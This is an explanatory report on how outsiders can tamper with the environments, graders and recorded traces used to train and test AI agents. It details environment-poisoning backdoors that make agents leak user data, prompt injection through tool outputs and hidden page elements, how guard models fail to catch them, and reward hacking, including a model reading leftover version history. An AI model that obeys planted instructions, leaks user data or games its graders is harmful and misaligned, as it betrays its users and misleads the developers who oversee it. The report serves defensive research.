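# Protecting the training and evaluation environments of AI agents from outside tampering

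## How agents are trained and tested, and who can change what they see

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a command line, a web browser or a search engine. It works on a task over many steps, choosing an action, reading the result and choosing again. Developers train agents by having them attempt large numbers of tasks and reinforcing whatever scores well. They test agents by counting the tasks they get right. Training and testing both take place in an environment that usually includes web pages, software and scoring programs the developer did not write. An outsider who changes any of these may change what the agent learns or make its test scores misleading.

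The method became standard within about two years. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, raised a model's score on a US mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9% by rewarding correct final answers, with no human-written solutions to imitate. Newer training tasks need an environment for the model to work in, whereas maths problems need almost none. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research organisation Epoch AI, report that outside firms build code repositories, imitation websites and copies of office software for AI companies to train on. They cite a press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on such environments in a single year.

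### The parts of a task

This section defines its terms using two example tasks. In the coding task, the agent must fix a bug in a Python library so that the project's tests pass. In the browsing task, an example from Barber and Denain, the agent must search a copy of a holiday-rental site for the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a given city for given dates.

The *environment* is everything the agent acts on during the task, and the program that scores its work. For the bug fix, that means the library's files, the other packages it depends on, the operating system and the tests. For the rental search, it means the site with its listings, prices and filters, and the program that checks the answer. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026), a system that generates command-line tasks in bulk, stores each task as a folder with an instruction, the files that set up the computer, a reference solution, test scripts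 and a configuration file. The test script writes the score as a single number to a text file. Training depends on that number, so anyone who can edit a file that affects it can influence what the model learns.

An *episode* is one attempt by an agent at one task, from start to score; "trial" and "rollout" mean the same thing. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark in which models resolve real software issues with machine-checked proofs, each episode runs in a container, an isolated software environment that works like a small separate computer. The agent starts with the project's files as they were just before a person fixed the issue, and it has 250 steps. The designers first remove the project's later history, because it contains that fix. They also run the proof checker outside the container and give it only the file the agent wrote.

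A *trace* (or trajectory) is the record of an episode. *ARISE* (2026) writes it as τ = (a₁, o₁, …, a_T, o_T), where each *a* is an action the model took and each *o* is an observation the environment returned. On a real rental site, the observations would include descriptions written by strangers.

A *grader* is the program, model or person that decides whether an attempt succeeded. In training, its verdict becomes the *reward*. For the coding task, the grader is the set of tests. For web tasks, *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) uses a program that inspects the state of the site at the end of the episode and returns pass or fail. This is safer than trusting the agent's closing message. As Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out, an agent can say it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

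*UI-Mate* (2026), which builds tasks for agents that operate graphical software, requires at minimum that a grader return 0 on the untouched starting state and 1 on a completed reference state. This is a low bar because it doesn't test the grader on any other state an agent might reach. *UI-Mate* adds a second stage to test whether the grader captures the instruction.

Many graders in use make errors even when no one has tampered with them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two widely used collections of coding tasks in which 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted a wrong patch. Graders can err just as badly by rejecting correct answers. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, where one fault was a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After a researcher fixed the bugs and gave the model a less restrictive set-up,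 it scored 95%. Anyone looking for signs of tampering in a benchmark has to distinguish them from ordinary errors like these.

### How a score changes the model

Reinforcement learning uses scores to change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and the grader scores each attempt. The training program compares each score with the rest of the group, then adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

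The comparison follows a short formula, which Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, give for agents:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

Here rᵢ is the score of attempt *i*, and Aᵢ, its "advantage", is the weight the attempt carries in the update. Suppose the agent tries the bug fix eight times and passes twice. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the mean is 0.25. The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433 if we divide by the group size, as *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) does. Each pass therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58.

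Now let the grader wrongly pass one of the six failures. The mean rises to 0.375 and the standard deviation to about 0.484.

| Attempts | Correct grading | One false pass |
|---|---|---|
| Two real fixes | +1.73 | +1.29 |
| The misgraded attempt | −0.58 | +1.29 |
| Five other failures | −0.58 | −0.77 |

The update now reinforces the misgraded attempt, which it should have discouraged, as strongly as a real fix, and it reinforces each real fix a quarter less than before. In some variants of the method, which don't divide by the standard deviation, the misgraded attempt's advantage still changes sign, from −0.25 to +0.625.

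A false pass has more influence on hard tasks. If all eight attempts fail and the grader is right, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. A single false pass in that group gets +2.65, and it is the only behaviour the update encourages. Barber and Denain's interviewees want tasks that the model rarely solves, but with at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts.

The weight also applies to the whole attempt. Zhang and colleagues note that agent training often relies on one score for an entire trace, which makes it difficult to tell which tool call led to the success. If an agent follows a planted suggestion halfway through the bug fix and the tests still pass, the update reinforces following the suggestion as well as fixing the bug.

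One misgraded attempt among many thousands matters little, but repeated errors can matter, depending on their pattern. Rad and colleagues analysed random errors. They define J as the share of correct attempts that the grader passes minus the share of wrong attempts that it passes. A grader that passes 90% of correct and 30% of wrong attempts has J = 0.6. They predict mathematically that the model still learns, but more slowly, when J is above zero, and gets steadily worse when J is below zero. They found the same switch at zero in training runs on Python problems with deliberately corrupted scores.

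Tampering is more likely to introduce consistent errors than random ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on decimal arithmetic using graders with consistent flaws. One grader accepted answers close to the right one. By about step 50 it was passing nearly everything, and learning stalled. Other graders accepted any answer containing a chosen keyword. With one keyword, the model levelled off below its normal performance. With another, accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under clean grading, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of grader errors. The grader's error rate at the start of training did not predict which outcome would follow, because the model learned to produce answers that triggered the flaw.

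How far this carries over to agents is uncertain. Gupta and Joshi found no study that trained agents on multi-step tasks while measuring grader error, and 44 of the 46 training studies in their review used models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The arithmetic of false passes is the same for any task, but outsiders can only guess how much damage they do in a large agent-training run.

### Four channels

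Material from outside the developer reaches agents by four main routes.

Live tools and web access give outsiders the most direct way to change what an agent sees. *OpenWebRL* (2026) trains browser agents on real websites, where layouts shift, pop-ups appear and pages fail to load between one attempt and the next. Its software logs why each episode ended, so that researchers can distinguish an agent's mistakes from a broken site. Such a log would not record a failure if a page loaded normally but contained altered text. The usual alternative is to use a copy of the site. *TimeWarp* (2026) contrasts tests on the live internet, which changes outside anyone's control, with tests on replicas in containers.

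The results a search tool returns during training can shape an agent's lasting habits. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) compared an agent trained with a live search engine to one trained with a simulated engine whose result snippets deliberately left out detail. It reports that both agents began by opening about 2.5 full pages per task. The agent with the thin snippets learned to open 4.0, and the agent with real snippets dropped to 1.5. The researchers controlled the snippets and wanted this effect, but the experiment shows that someone can steer an agent's behaviour by changing only the snippets, not the grader.

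Scraped web pages first reach a language model during pretraining, its initial training on huge collections of text copied from the web. Some agent environments also use copied pages instead of a live web connection. *REDSearcher* (2026) built an offline search environment from Wikipedia dumps and saved search results, and the *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes one based on a 2024 Wikipedia database. An offline copy keeps out later edits, but any edit made before the copying stays in it, even if the live page is later corrected.

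Programmers download software libraries from package registries, which are public services such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Setting up the coding task normally means installing several libraries, and each runs its own code inside the environment. Registries of AI models raise a similar problem. In *RLAR* (2026), an agent searches the public hub Hugging Face for a suitable reward model (a model trained to score answers), downloads it and installs it as a grader, so a stranger's upload can determine the reward.

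The last route is infrastructure shared between runs, where another agent may have written what an agent reads. In some internal tests, Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading version history left by earlier attempts at the same task. Caches, file stores and package servers can also carry material between runs. A single system may combine several routes. For example, the container service that OpenAI describes in its 2026 incident report gave each run its own container with a shell, a browser and package installation. The service also used internal package mirrors (servers that store copies of public packages) and, for some workloads, a web cache.

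### The questions a threat model answers

A threat model states who might attack a system, by what route and for what purpose. For training and test environments, it needs to answer four questions.

- *Who can write to the channel?* Anyone can edit many wiki pages. A package needs its maintainer's account, or a stolen password for it. Other writers include a contractor who supplies tasks and an agent in a neighbouring run.
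- *Which stage reads it?* Pretraining, fine-tuning on recorded traces, reinforcement learning and testing all consume outside material. In fine-tuning the model imitates the trace directly, with no group of rival attempts to compare it with. In testing the model's weights stay as they were, and the damage is to what people believe about it.
- *What does the writer want?* The aim may be to degrade the model generally, to implant a specific hidden behaviour, or to steer it, for example towards one company's products. It may also be only to raise or lower a score.
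- *How long does the change last?*

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) classifies attacks by how long they last. An attack may last for a single call to the model or for one working session, persist across sessions in the agent's stored memory, or sit in the training data or weights. Chu sorted 116 papers this way and found no benchmark that tests for either of the two longest-lasting kinds. Chu did the sorting alone, so the exact counts are uncertain, but a few misclassified papers are less likely to explain the complete absence of such benchmarks.

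Two basic attacks are near opposite ends of that scale. *Prompt injection* is text in a page or tool output that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. In the rental search, a landlord might add a line to a listing's description telling AI agents to report it as the cheapest. The attack works only if the agent reads that line, and it doesn't affect later episodes once the landlord deletes it. A *backdoor* is learned behaviour that appears only when a particular cue, the *trigger*, is present. A coding agent with a backdoor might write sound code on ordinary tasks but flawed code when a file contains the trigger. Normal tests don't contain the trigger, so they don't reveal the backdoor. Researchers measure both attacks by their *attack success rate*, the share of test tasks in which the agent behaves as the attacker intended.

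*Poisoning* is tampering with material a model learns from to change the trained model. If a developer records an episode in which the agent obeyed text planted on a web page, and then trains on that record, the text can still affect the model after the page is gone.

### Tampering, contamination and reward hacking

*Tampering* is a deliberate, unauthorised change to an environment by an outsider. Two related problems do not require an attacker. *Contamination* is unintended leakage into an environment, as when test answers turn up on a public page. In *reward hacking*, an agent earns a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees gives the examples of looking up a solution online and reading the project's future changes.

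A real event can involve more than one of contamination, reward hacking and tampering. The version history that Claude read was contamination, because earlier attempts had left it there by accident. Using it to score well was a form of reward hacking. If an outsider had planted the same history to inflate the model's results, that would have been tampering, and the score would have looked the same. In each case the score rises without a gain in the ability it is supposed to measure, and the cause can't be determined from the score alone. The trace may show the cause if someone reads it, but to establish tampering an investigator also needs a record of who changed the environment.

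If a model has already seen a benchmark's problems in training, its rising score may also hide a faulty grader. Gupta and Joshi discuss a case in which training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its score on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems, by 21.4 points, against 29.1 points with correct rewards. One explanation is contamination, since the model could reproduce the rest of the problem for 54.6% of the set when given the first 60% of each, while a comparable Llama model could do so for only 3.8%. Researchers still dispute this explanation, and some attribute the gain to side effects of the training algorithm or to the model's prior strength. Whichever explanation is right, if someone had replaced the grader with one that gave random rewards, a team watching only this benchmark could still have seen most of the expected improvement.

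The damage can also spread beyond the run where it began. In another experiment in Gupta and Joshi's review, researchers fine-tuned six models on a set of traces, only 1.2% of which contained reward hacking. Two models began hacking within 100 steps of later reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Selecting traces by whether the attempt had truly succeeded, rather than by its recorded score, removed the inherited behaviour. This requires a second, better grader, which the developer of a large trace collection may not have.

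## Compromised web pages and tools in the collection of training traces

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested whether tampered web pages and tool outputs can plant a backdoor in a model that learns from recorded traces, an attack they call *environment poisoning*. After training, their agents leaked user data on 92% to 100% of the test tasks that contained the planted text. The team, mostly from the software company ServiceNow and the Montreal institute Mila, presented the work at an Association for Computing Machinery conference in San José in May 2026.

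### How a teacher agent produces training data

Human demonstrations of web browsing or tool use are expensive, so developers often run a strong model, the *teacher*, record its traces and fine-tune a smaller, cheaper *student* to imitate them. Recording first and training later lets developers filter, rebalance and reuse the traces, as *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) points out, but they can reuse a bad trace just as easily.

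Student models pick up much of how their teachers work. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared 284 traces from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 498 from SWE-agent-LM-32B, a coding agent trained on traces from that Claude model. The student inherited the teacher's full vocabulary of actions.

For web browsing, Boisvert and colleagues collected traces with a method called NNetNav. Hundreds of explorer agents, each assigned a different personality, browse websites. Every four steps, up to a limit of 40, another model reads a summary of what the explorer has done and writes a goal that would explain it. A third model scores how well the trace makes sense as an attempt at that goal, and the software keeps only traces with high scores. All three roles run on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. No person has to pick the pages, write the tasks or read the results, which makes the method cheap but also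 means that a tampered page can go unnoticed.

### Three places to attack

Boisvert and colleagues compare three attackers who all want the same backdoor. When an agent with this backdoor reads something containing the trigger, it sends private data to a server the attacker controls.

- *Poisoned traces.* The attacker poses as a data supplier and hands the developer traces that contain the trigger followed by the harmful action.
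- *A backdoored base model.* The attacker publishes a useful model that already has the backdoor. The developer downloads it and fine-tunes it on clean data.
- *A poisoned environment.* The attacker controls only a web page, tool or service that the teacher will come across while recording.

The third attack makes a small change to one observation. Normally the teacher receives some content *o* and takes a sensible action. On the tampered page it receives o† = (o, t, j), where *t* is the trigger and *j* is a set of injected instructions. The attacker chooses *j* so that the teacher will probably respond with the harmful action a†. If it does, the developer's own software saves the pair (o†, a†) for training, the same pair a dishonest data supplier would have written by hand.

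So the attacker doesn't need access to the training set, the model's weights or the training settings. Boisvert and colleagues assume that the attacker knows how the agent receives pages and which actions it can take, because a badly formatted action would fail. Public agent frameworks document both.

Using a trustworthy teacher doesn't remove the problem. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), discussing earlier work by De Muri and colleagues, explains that an ordinary backdoor is rather hard for a teacher to pass on because its trigger rarely appears in the recorded text. Environment poisoning avoids this difficulty by putting both the trigger and the response into the traces. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) used comparison students to separate the effect of a backdoored teacher from that of the triggered examples. The examples accounted for nearly all of the effect with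 Llama and Gemma models, but the teacher was essential with Qwen, whose student was the smallest. Those experiments used a backdoor that made chat models refuse requests, so they are only indirect evidence about agents.

### How many poisoned samples it takes

Boisvert and colleagues first wrote poisoned traces directly to see how few would suffice, and then tampered with an environment. For the first step they used two benchmarks, τ-Bench and WebArena. In τ-Bench, the agent acts as a customer service representative who looks up and changes orders for a simulated customer. In WebArena, it works on functioning copies of websites.

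The τ-Bench experiment used about 4,000 clean samples from successful attempts at retail tasks. Adding 40 poisoned samples had no effect, but adding 80 produced an attack success rate of 1%, and adding 100 raised it to 97%. On WebArena, 225 was the smallest number of poisoned samples that produced any successful attacks, and 454 produced a success rate of 99%. The team notes that researchers studying pretraining have also found that a small number of poisoned documents is enough for an attack to succeed.

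The thresholds don't seem to be universal, so a developer can't rely on any one of them as a safe level. *SilentCall* (2026), which trained agents to make a tool call without telling the user, varied the amounts of poisoned and clean data separately across 161 runs. Whether the backdoor took hold depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data, and it never took hold with fewer than 750.

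### The environment-poisoning experiments

In the τ-Bench version, the attacker controls one of the agent's tools, which looks legitimate, and adds instructions to the text it returns. These tell the agent to send the customer's personal details to a remote server. In the WebArena version, the researchers added a hidden element to pages the explorers visited. A human visitor would not see it, but the agent would because it reads the page's underlying structure. The instructions in this element ask for the user's goal.

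They then fine-tuned a student on each set of traces and tested it on new tasks, with the same injected text in place. They ran the 115 τ-Bench tasks three times and the 165 WebArena tasks twice.

| | τ-Bench | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Student model | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Training samples | about 4,000 | about 54,000 |
| Poisoned samples | 200 (5%) | 1,242 (2.3%) |
| Attack success before training | 17% | 41% |
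| Attack success after training | 100% | 91.65% |
| Task success before training | 22.6% | 0.6% |
| Task success after training | 43.8% | 16.3% |

The WebArena samples had to pass both NNetNav filters, the model that writes a goal for each trace and the model that scores how well the trace matches that goal. Neither model is meant to judge whether individual actions are safe. Boisvert, Puri and Drouin explain in a company blog post, *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, that such traces look valid because the agent still completes its main task.

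The ordinary traces produced the rise in task success. The poisoned student scored 43.8%, far above the untrained model, but a Qwen 7B student trained on clean retail traces scored 41.7%, and with a margin of about 2.7 points on each figure the two are indistinguishable. The researchers describe the rise as camouflage, and warn that a developer might select the compromised model because it appears to be better. The poisoning did not show in the task score, but these results give no reason to think a developer would prefer a poisoned student to a clean one.

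Task scores miss only attacks that still let the agent complete its task. When the researchers wrote poisoned traces that taught a WebArena agent to leave for an attacker's website, the attack succeeded 69% of the time and the agent completed only 5% of its tasks. Copying data to a server is easier to hide because the agent can continue its task afterwards.

### Is this only prompt injection?

The students were tested with the same text that had fooled the teacher. One objection is that the text would have fooled them even without the training.

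Boisvert and colleagues raise this issue and address it in the "before training" row of the table. The untrained models obeyed the injected text 17% of the time on τ-Bench and 41% on WebArena. Training on the poisoned traces raised those rates by 83 and about 51 percentage points, a large effect that persists after the tampered page is gone.

This answers the simple form of the objection, but two gaps remain. One is the comparison with the untrained Llama model, which completed 0.6% of WebArena tasks and so could barely operate the interface. It may sometimes have failed to leak data because it couldn't do anything properly. A student trained on clean traces would be a better control, since it would show how much of the increase came from learning to use tools in general. The gap matters less for τ-Bench, where the untrained model could already complete more than a fifth of the tasks.

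The attack as tested also differs from the attack as defined. The definition separates the harmless-looking trigger *t* from the instructions *j*, which suggests that an attacker could later use the trigger alone. In the experiment, however, the full injected text served as the trigger, so the team showed that an agent can become far more likely to follow one particular injection. They did show that harmless-looking triggers work when the attacker writes the traces directly. It is still unknown whether a student can learn such a trigger from a tampered environment and then respond to it without the instructions.

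The action recorded after the injected text matters at least as much as the text itself. *RAISED* (2026), a defence against prompt injection, uses almost the same ingredients for the opposite purpose. It inserts injections into the tool outputs of recorded traces, but trains the student to match what the teacher did on the clean version. It uses 10,000 traces per model, half of them with injections. A trace with a planted instruction is a useful training example if the teacher ignored the instruction and a harmful one if the teacher obeyed it. Discarding every trace that contains suspicious text would therefore remove useful examples along with harmful ones.

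### Screening the traces before training

Boisvert and colleagues gave the poisoned datasets to four *guard models*, which are language models trained to classify text as safe or harmful. The true positive rate is the share of poisoned samples that a guard model flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean samples that it flags by mistake. These are the results for environment poisoning:

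| Guard model | WebArena: true positives | WebArena: false positives | τ-Bench: true positives | τ-Bench: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AprielGuard | 69.3% | 0.0% | 9.7% | 6.5% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 6.6% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 50.3% |
| Granite Guardian | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

Two of the four guard models detected nothing. The researchers think the injected text also manipulated the guard models, since detection was even lower than for traces they had poisoned directly. That is possible, but the declines on WebArena are weak evidence for it, because detection fell only from 0.11% to zero for Granite Guardian and from 0.99% to zero for Qwen3Guard. AprielGuard's detection rate rose from 3.2% to 69.3%.

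On τ-Bench, most flags were false. With 200 poisoned and 3,800 clean samples, AprielGuard's rates imply about 19 correct flags and 247 false ones. GPT-OSS-Safeguard would flag about 42 poisoned samples and 1,900 clean ones, because it reacts to the addresses and credit card details common in retail conversations. Deleting everything it flagged would remove half the clean data and raise the poisoned share from 5% to nearly 8%. However, the researchers counted a detection only if the guard model flagged the right turn of the conversation, so a developer who dropped every trace with a flag anywhere would probably catch more than 20.8% of the poisoned ones.

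Boisvert and colleagues infer that enough poisoned samples would get past the filter for the attack to work. For τ-Bench, they calculate that 158 would remain, well above the 100 that had produced 97% attack success. For WebArena they give 372, although a detection rate of 69.3% leaves about 381. This discrepancy doesn't affect the argument. A bigger weakness is that both figures fall between 225, the fewest samples that had any effect on WebArena, and 454, which were nearly always effective, so attack success could be low or high. The thresholds also come from directly written traces with a different trigger. The team did not test the inference by training a student on the filtered data.

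The WebArena result for AprielGuard seems more useful for alerting people to poisoning than for filtering it out. It would flag around 860 poisoned samples and fewer than 30 clean ones, even if its false positive rate is as high as rounding allows. Anyone who opened a handful of the flagged samples would see the same planted text each time and could search the rest of the collection for it. This works because the experiment used one fixed text, and it requires human review, which unsupervised collection is meant to avoid. Still, "fail to detect" in the paper's abstract is too strong for this case. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, goes further and says that screening tools classified all the poisoned samples as benign, which the revised figures contradict.

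Filtering for unusual-looking text is not a dependable defense either, because it would miss the triggers that models learn most easily. When the researchers poisoned 5% of the WebArena traces, a trigger written in ordinary, readable prose worked 98.2% of the time, compared with 8.4% for a random-looking string of the same length.

Checking the agent while it ran did not help much. The team set up Granite Guardian and LlamaFirewall to end a task whenever they flagged something the agent read or did. Neither changed the 100% attack success rate on τ-Bench. On WebArena, the rate was 91.65% without either, 84.55% with LlamaFirewall, and 92.73% with Granite Guardian.

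Other researchers have found similar weaknesses in guard models. *ASEval* (2026) tested two on agents under attack. Qwen3Guard caught 3.3% to 17.8% of harmful runs and wrongly flagged 2.7% to 5.2% of benign conversations, while Llama-Guard-3 caught at most 5.6% of harmful runs. Boisvert and colleagues attribute such weaknesses to judging each input and output separately. Sending a customer's address to a server may be part of the job or theft, and it is impossible to tell which without knowing the user's request and the earlier steps.

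Judging the whole trace should therefore help, but it isn't yet reliable. *DriftNet* (2026) cites a benchmark on which the best frontier models reached an F1 score of 76.7% when sorting complete traces into safe and unsafe. (F1 combines the share of bad traces caught with the share of flags that are correct.) *DriftNet* also criticises a labelling scheme that groups traces where the agent resisted an injection with traces that never contained one. *AgentDrift* (2026) labels hijacked traces step by step, so a screener can learn where an agent stopped working for the user.

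### Whether later training removes the backdoor

Developers usually train a model further after its first round of fine-tuning, so a backdoor would matter less if this training quickly removed it. Boisvert and colleagues tested whether it would. They took models trained on heavily poisoned data, with half of the τ-Bench samples or a quarter of the WebArena samples poisoned, and fine-tuned them on thousands of clean samples. Attack success stayed above 90% on τ-Bench and at 100% on WebArena.

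*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more encouraging result with coding agents. Clean fine-tuning reduced attack success from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. The amount of retraining probably explains part of the disagreement. The largest τ-Bench run made two passes through 5,000 samples in batches of 32, or roughly 310 updates, at a tenth of the learning rate used to implant the backdoor. Zhan and colleagues ran 3,000 updates. Their models, tasks and triggers also differed, so the comparison can't show that more retraining would have cleaned the τ-Bench models.

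Both teams found that reinforcement learning removed little of the backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues trained a poisoned τ-Bench model with GRPO on 200 clean retail tasks, rewarding it only for completing them. After three passes, task success had risen from 35.4% to 45.3%, while attack success had barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. In Zhan and colleagues' work, reinforcement learning left most of the surviving backdoor in place, with final rates of 7%, 20% and 8%.

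None of the 200 tasks contained the trigger, so nothing prompted the model to leak data and GRPO had no leaks to discourage. Boisvert and colleagues suggest that future work try graders that score each step instead of only the outcome. Such a grader might catch a leak that an outcome score ignores, but it would also have no leaks to penalise unless the training tasks happened to include the trigger.

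This test partly closes what had been the study's main gap, its reliance on supervised fine-tuning. The starting figures match those of the model trained on directly written traces, whereas the environment-poisoned student had scored 43.8% and 100%. The experiment did not include the environment-poisoned student, though there is no obvious reason for it to behave differently.

An attacker who controls the base model can also make the backdoor more durable. Zhan and colleagues showed that extra training before release raised survival through clean fine-tuning from 20% to 74% in the 7-billion-parameter model. An attacker who controls only a web page can't do this, because the developer does all the training, so environment poisoning is the weaker attack in this respect. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) also reports a backdoor planted during pretraining that survived every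 later training stage.

Some targeted cleaning methods look promising. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026), whose team overlaps with that of the first study, examines a defender who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know the trigger. The defender installs a second, known backdoor and then trains the model to stop responding to it, hoping that the unknown one disappears too. In 115 experiments on an 8-billion-parameter model, installing the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and the unlearning step removed almost all the rest. When the attacker had installed up to four backdoors at once, the installation step erased only about 36%. Even where the harmful behaviour had gone, traces of the original trigger remained in the cleaned model's internal activity. The triggers tested were things such as a place name, a language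 or a formal writing style, so the method's effect on a long injected text is unknown.

### From simulated sites to real collection

None of these follow-up studies repeats the environment-poisoning experiment, which used only two student models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. The team tested more sizes using directly written traces at a 5% poisoning rate. Attack success was 47% at 3 billion parameters and 99.7% at 7, 14 and 32 billion, so larger models were no safer within that range. All of these open models are small compared with the ones leading companies sell.

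The teacher matters more than the student's size, since the attack fails if the teacher ignores the injected instructions. The WebArena explorers ran on Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model. A developer who uses a teacher that resists prompt injection better should collect fewer poisoned traces, but the published attack rates don't show how many fewer.

The researchers also chose how much of the environment to contaminate, whereas an attacker on the open web must first get the teacher to visit a tampered site. Boisvert and colleagues imagine an attacker who controls a large pool of websites. Collecting a few hundred poisoned samples may take fewer visits than the number suggests, because a sample in the NNetNav data is one step, and a single long visit to a tampered site could supply several. If *SilentCall* is right that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, mixing them into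 a bigger collection also gives a developer little protection.

The agent then has to meet the trigger again after release, for example by returning to the same page or tool, but it can be doing a different kind of work. When the team trained the 7-billion-parameter model on directly poisoned retail traces and moved it to airline bookings, the backdoor still worked 82% of the time, compared with 1% in the 3-billion-parameter model.

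Some newer agents learn from their own experience while in use, which removes the gap between collection and training. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a passing injection can permanently change such an agent's weights. Other agents turn past traces into written instructions, or "skills", that they consult later. *When Experience Becomes Instruction* (2026) attacked two such systems by supplying 10% of the traces behind a skill. The attack succeeded 91.0% of the time on one and 61.5% on the other, without changing any model's weights.

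## Third-party tasks, graders and training partners in reinforcement learning

A supplier of reinforcement learning tasks is in a stronger position to tamper with training than an attacker who plants instructions on a web page. The supplier writes the task, and often the grader too, and the developer then trains the model to score well on it. The web attacker needs a teacher model to obey the planted instructions while someone is recording it.

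### How developers obtain tasks

The most detailed public accounts of this trade date from around the start of 2026. In *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026), Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies that build environments for sale. Almost all were start-ups with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Barber and Denain report that older suppliers of human-labelled data, such as Surge, Mercor, Handshake and Turing, have also started selling environments.

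Their interviewees put the price of a single task at $200 to $2,000, and contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. A copy of an ordinary website costs around $20,000, while a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost $300,000. Exclusive use costs four to five times as much as shared use. Kourabi and Patel say most of the start-ups sell exclusively. When a supplier sells a bad task to several AI companies, it can reach all of them.

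Total spending is uncertain. The $1 billion that Anthropic reportedly discussed was planned spending for the year ahead. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, estimates that Anthropic actually spends tens of millions of dollars a year on coding and computer-use environments. It projects three- to fivefold growth into 2026, which would still leave spending below $500 million.

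AI companies also differ in how they buy training environments and data. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment firms, is often a new firm's first customer, and in most domains requires suppliers to build to specific sandbox frameworks. They think OpenAI uses fewer suppliers, and that researchers on separate teams drive purchases at Google DeepMind. The Information reports that individual teams or researchers often arrange their own contracts with data suppliers, whereas OpenAI has a central team for this. If a supplier were compromised, a company whose teams buy separately would probably take longer to work out which of its models had trained on that supplier's tasks.

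The supplier may not have written the task either. Software engineers build the environment, but doctors, lawyers and finance professionals on temporary contracts often design the tasks, write the expected solutions and specify what earns a reward. Managing these contractors is difficult, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees asked how a company can be sure that they are not simply using language models, or that anyone has verified their work.

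Public code is another large source of tasks. Kourabi and Patel describe the automated process behind SWE-rebench, a collection of Python tasks, and expect that AI companies do much the same. The process starts from about 450,000 proposed code changes in 30,000 public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. A language model writes the installation instructions for each task, and the project's tests are then run in a container. A task is kept only if at least one test fails before the original programmer's fix, all the failing tests pass after it, and no other test starts to fail. This leaves 21,336 tasks. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model.

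Those checks show that a task works, but not that its author was honest. The process only accepts code changes that add or modify tests, because those tests become the grader. So the stranger who wrote the fix has usually also written the tests that determine the reward.

Finally, there are open hubs. The start-up Prime Intellect runs one where anyone can obtain environments, and it pays bounties to people who build them.

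### What the buyer receives

*Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, a Sequoia Capital interview with two of the people behind that hub, describes an environment as a task, a "harness" through which the model acts, and a grading rubric. In practice, a buyer gets the task texts, the code of the simulated website or project, and a grader. These often come in a container image, a packaged copy of a complete file system that the buyer can start as many times as needed.

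The harness deserves more attention than it gets, because whoever writes it controls what the agent observes as well as its score. For example, the company HUD sells software that puts any program into a container together with a small server. The agent sends the server a command, such as a click, and the server performs it and returns what the agent sees next.

Kourabi and Patel report that buyers pay for a website copy once and reuse it for later models. Developers also keep the traces from earlier runs and use them in other stages of training. A tampered environment could therefore affect several generations of a model, including some that never trained on the environment itself.

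Buyers test tasks and graders for shortcuts that a model might find by accident, so they can miss a supplier who uses a task without shortcuts to plant a hidden behaviour in the model. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality, and said that a grader usually needs many rounds of revision to achieve it.

Closer review looks affordable. Mechanize, a supplier, estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during training, on top of the purchase price. An extra $200 of human review per task would add between 4% and 8% to the cost. Mechanize has an interest in arguing that cheap tasks end up wasting money, so its estimate may be high, but the review would have to cost several times more to become a serious obstacle.

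### Poisoning through the task text alone

An attacker may be able to plant a backdoor without changing the grader. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) did so in *Backdoors in RLVR* by adding tasks to the training set and changing nothing else. In RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a fixed rule scores each attempt, for example by comparing the final answer with a stored one.

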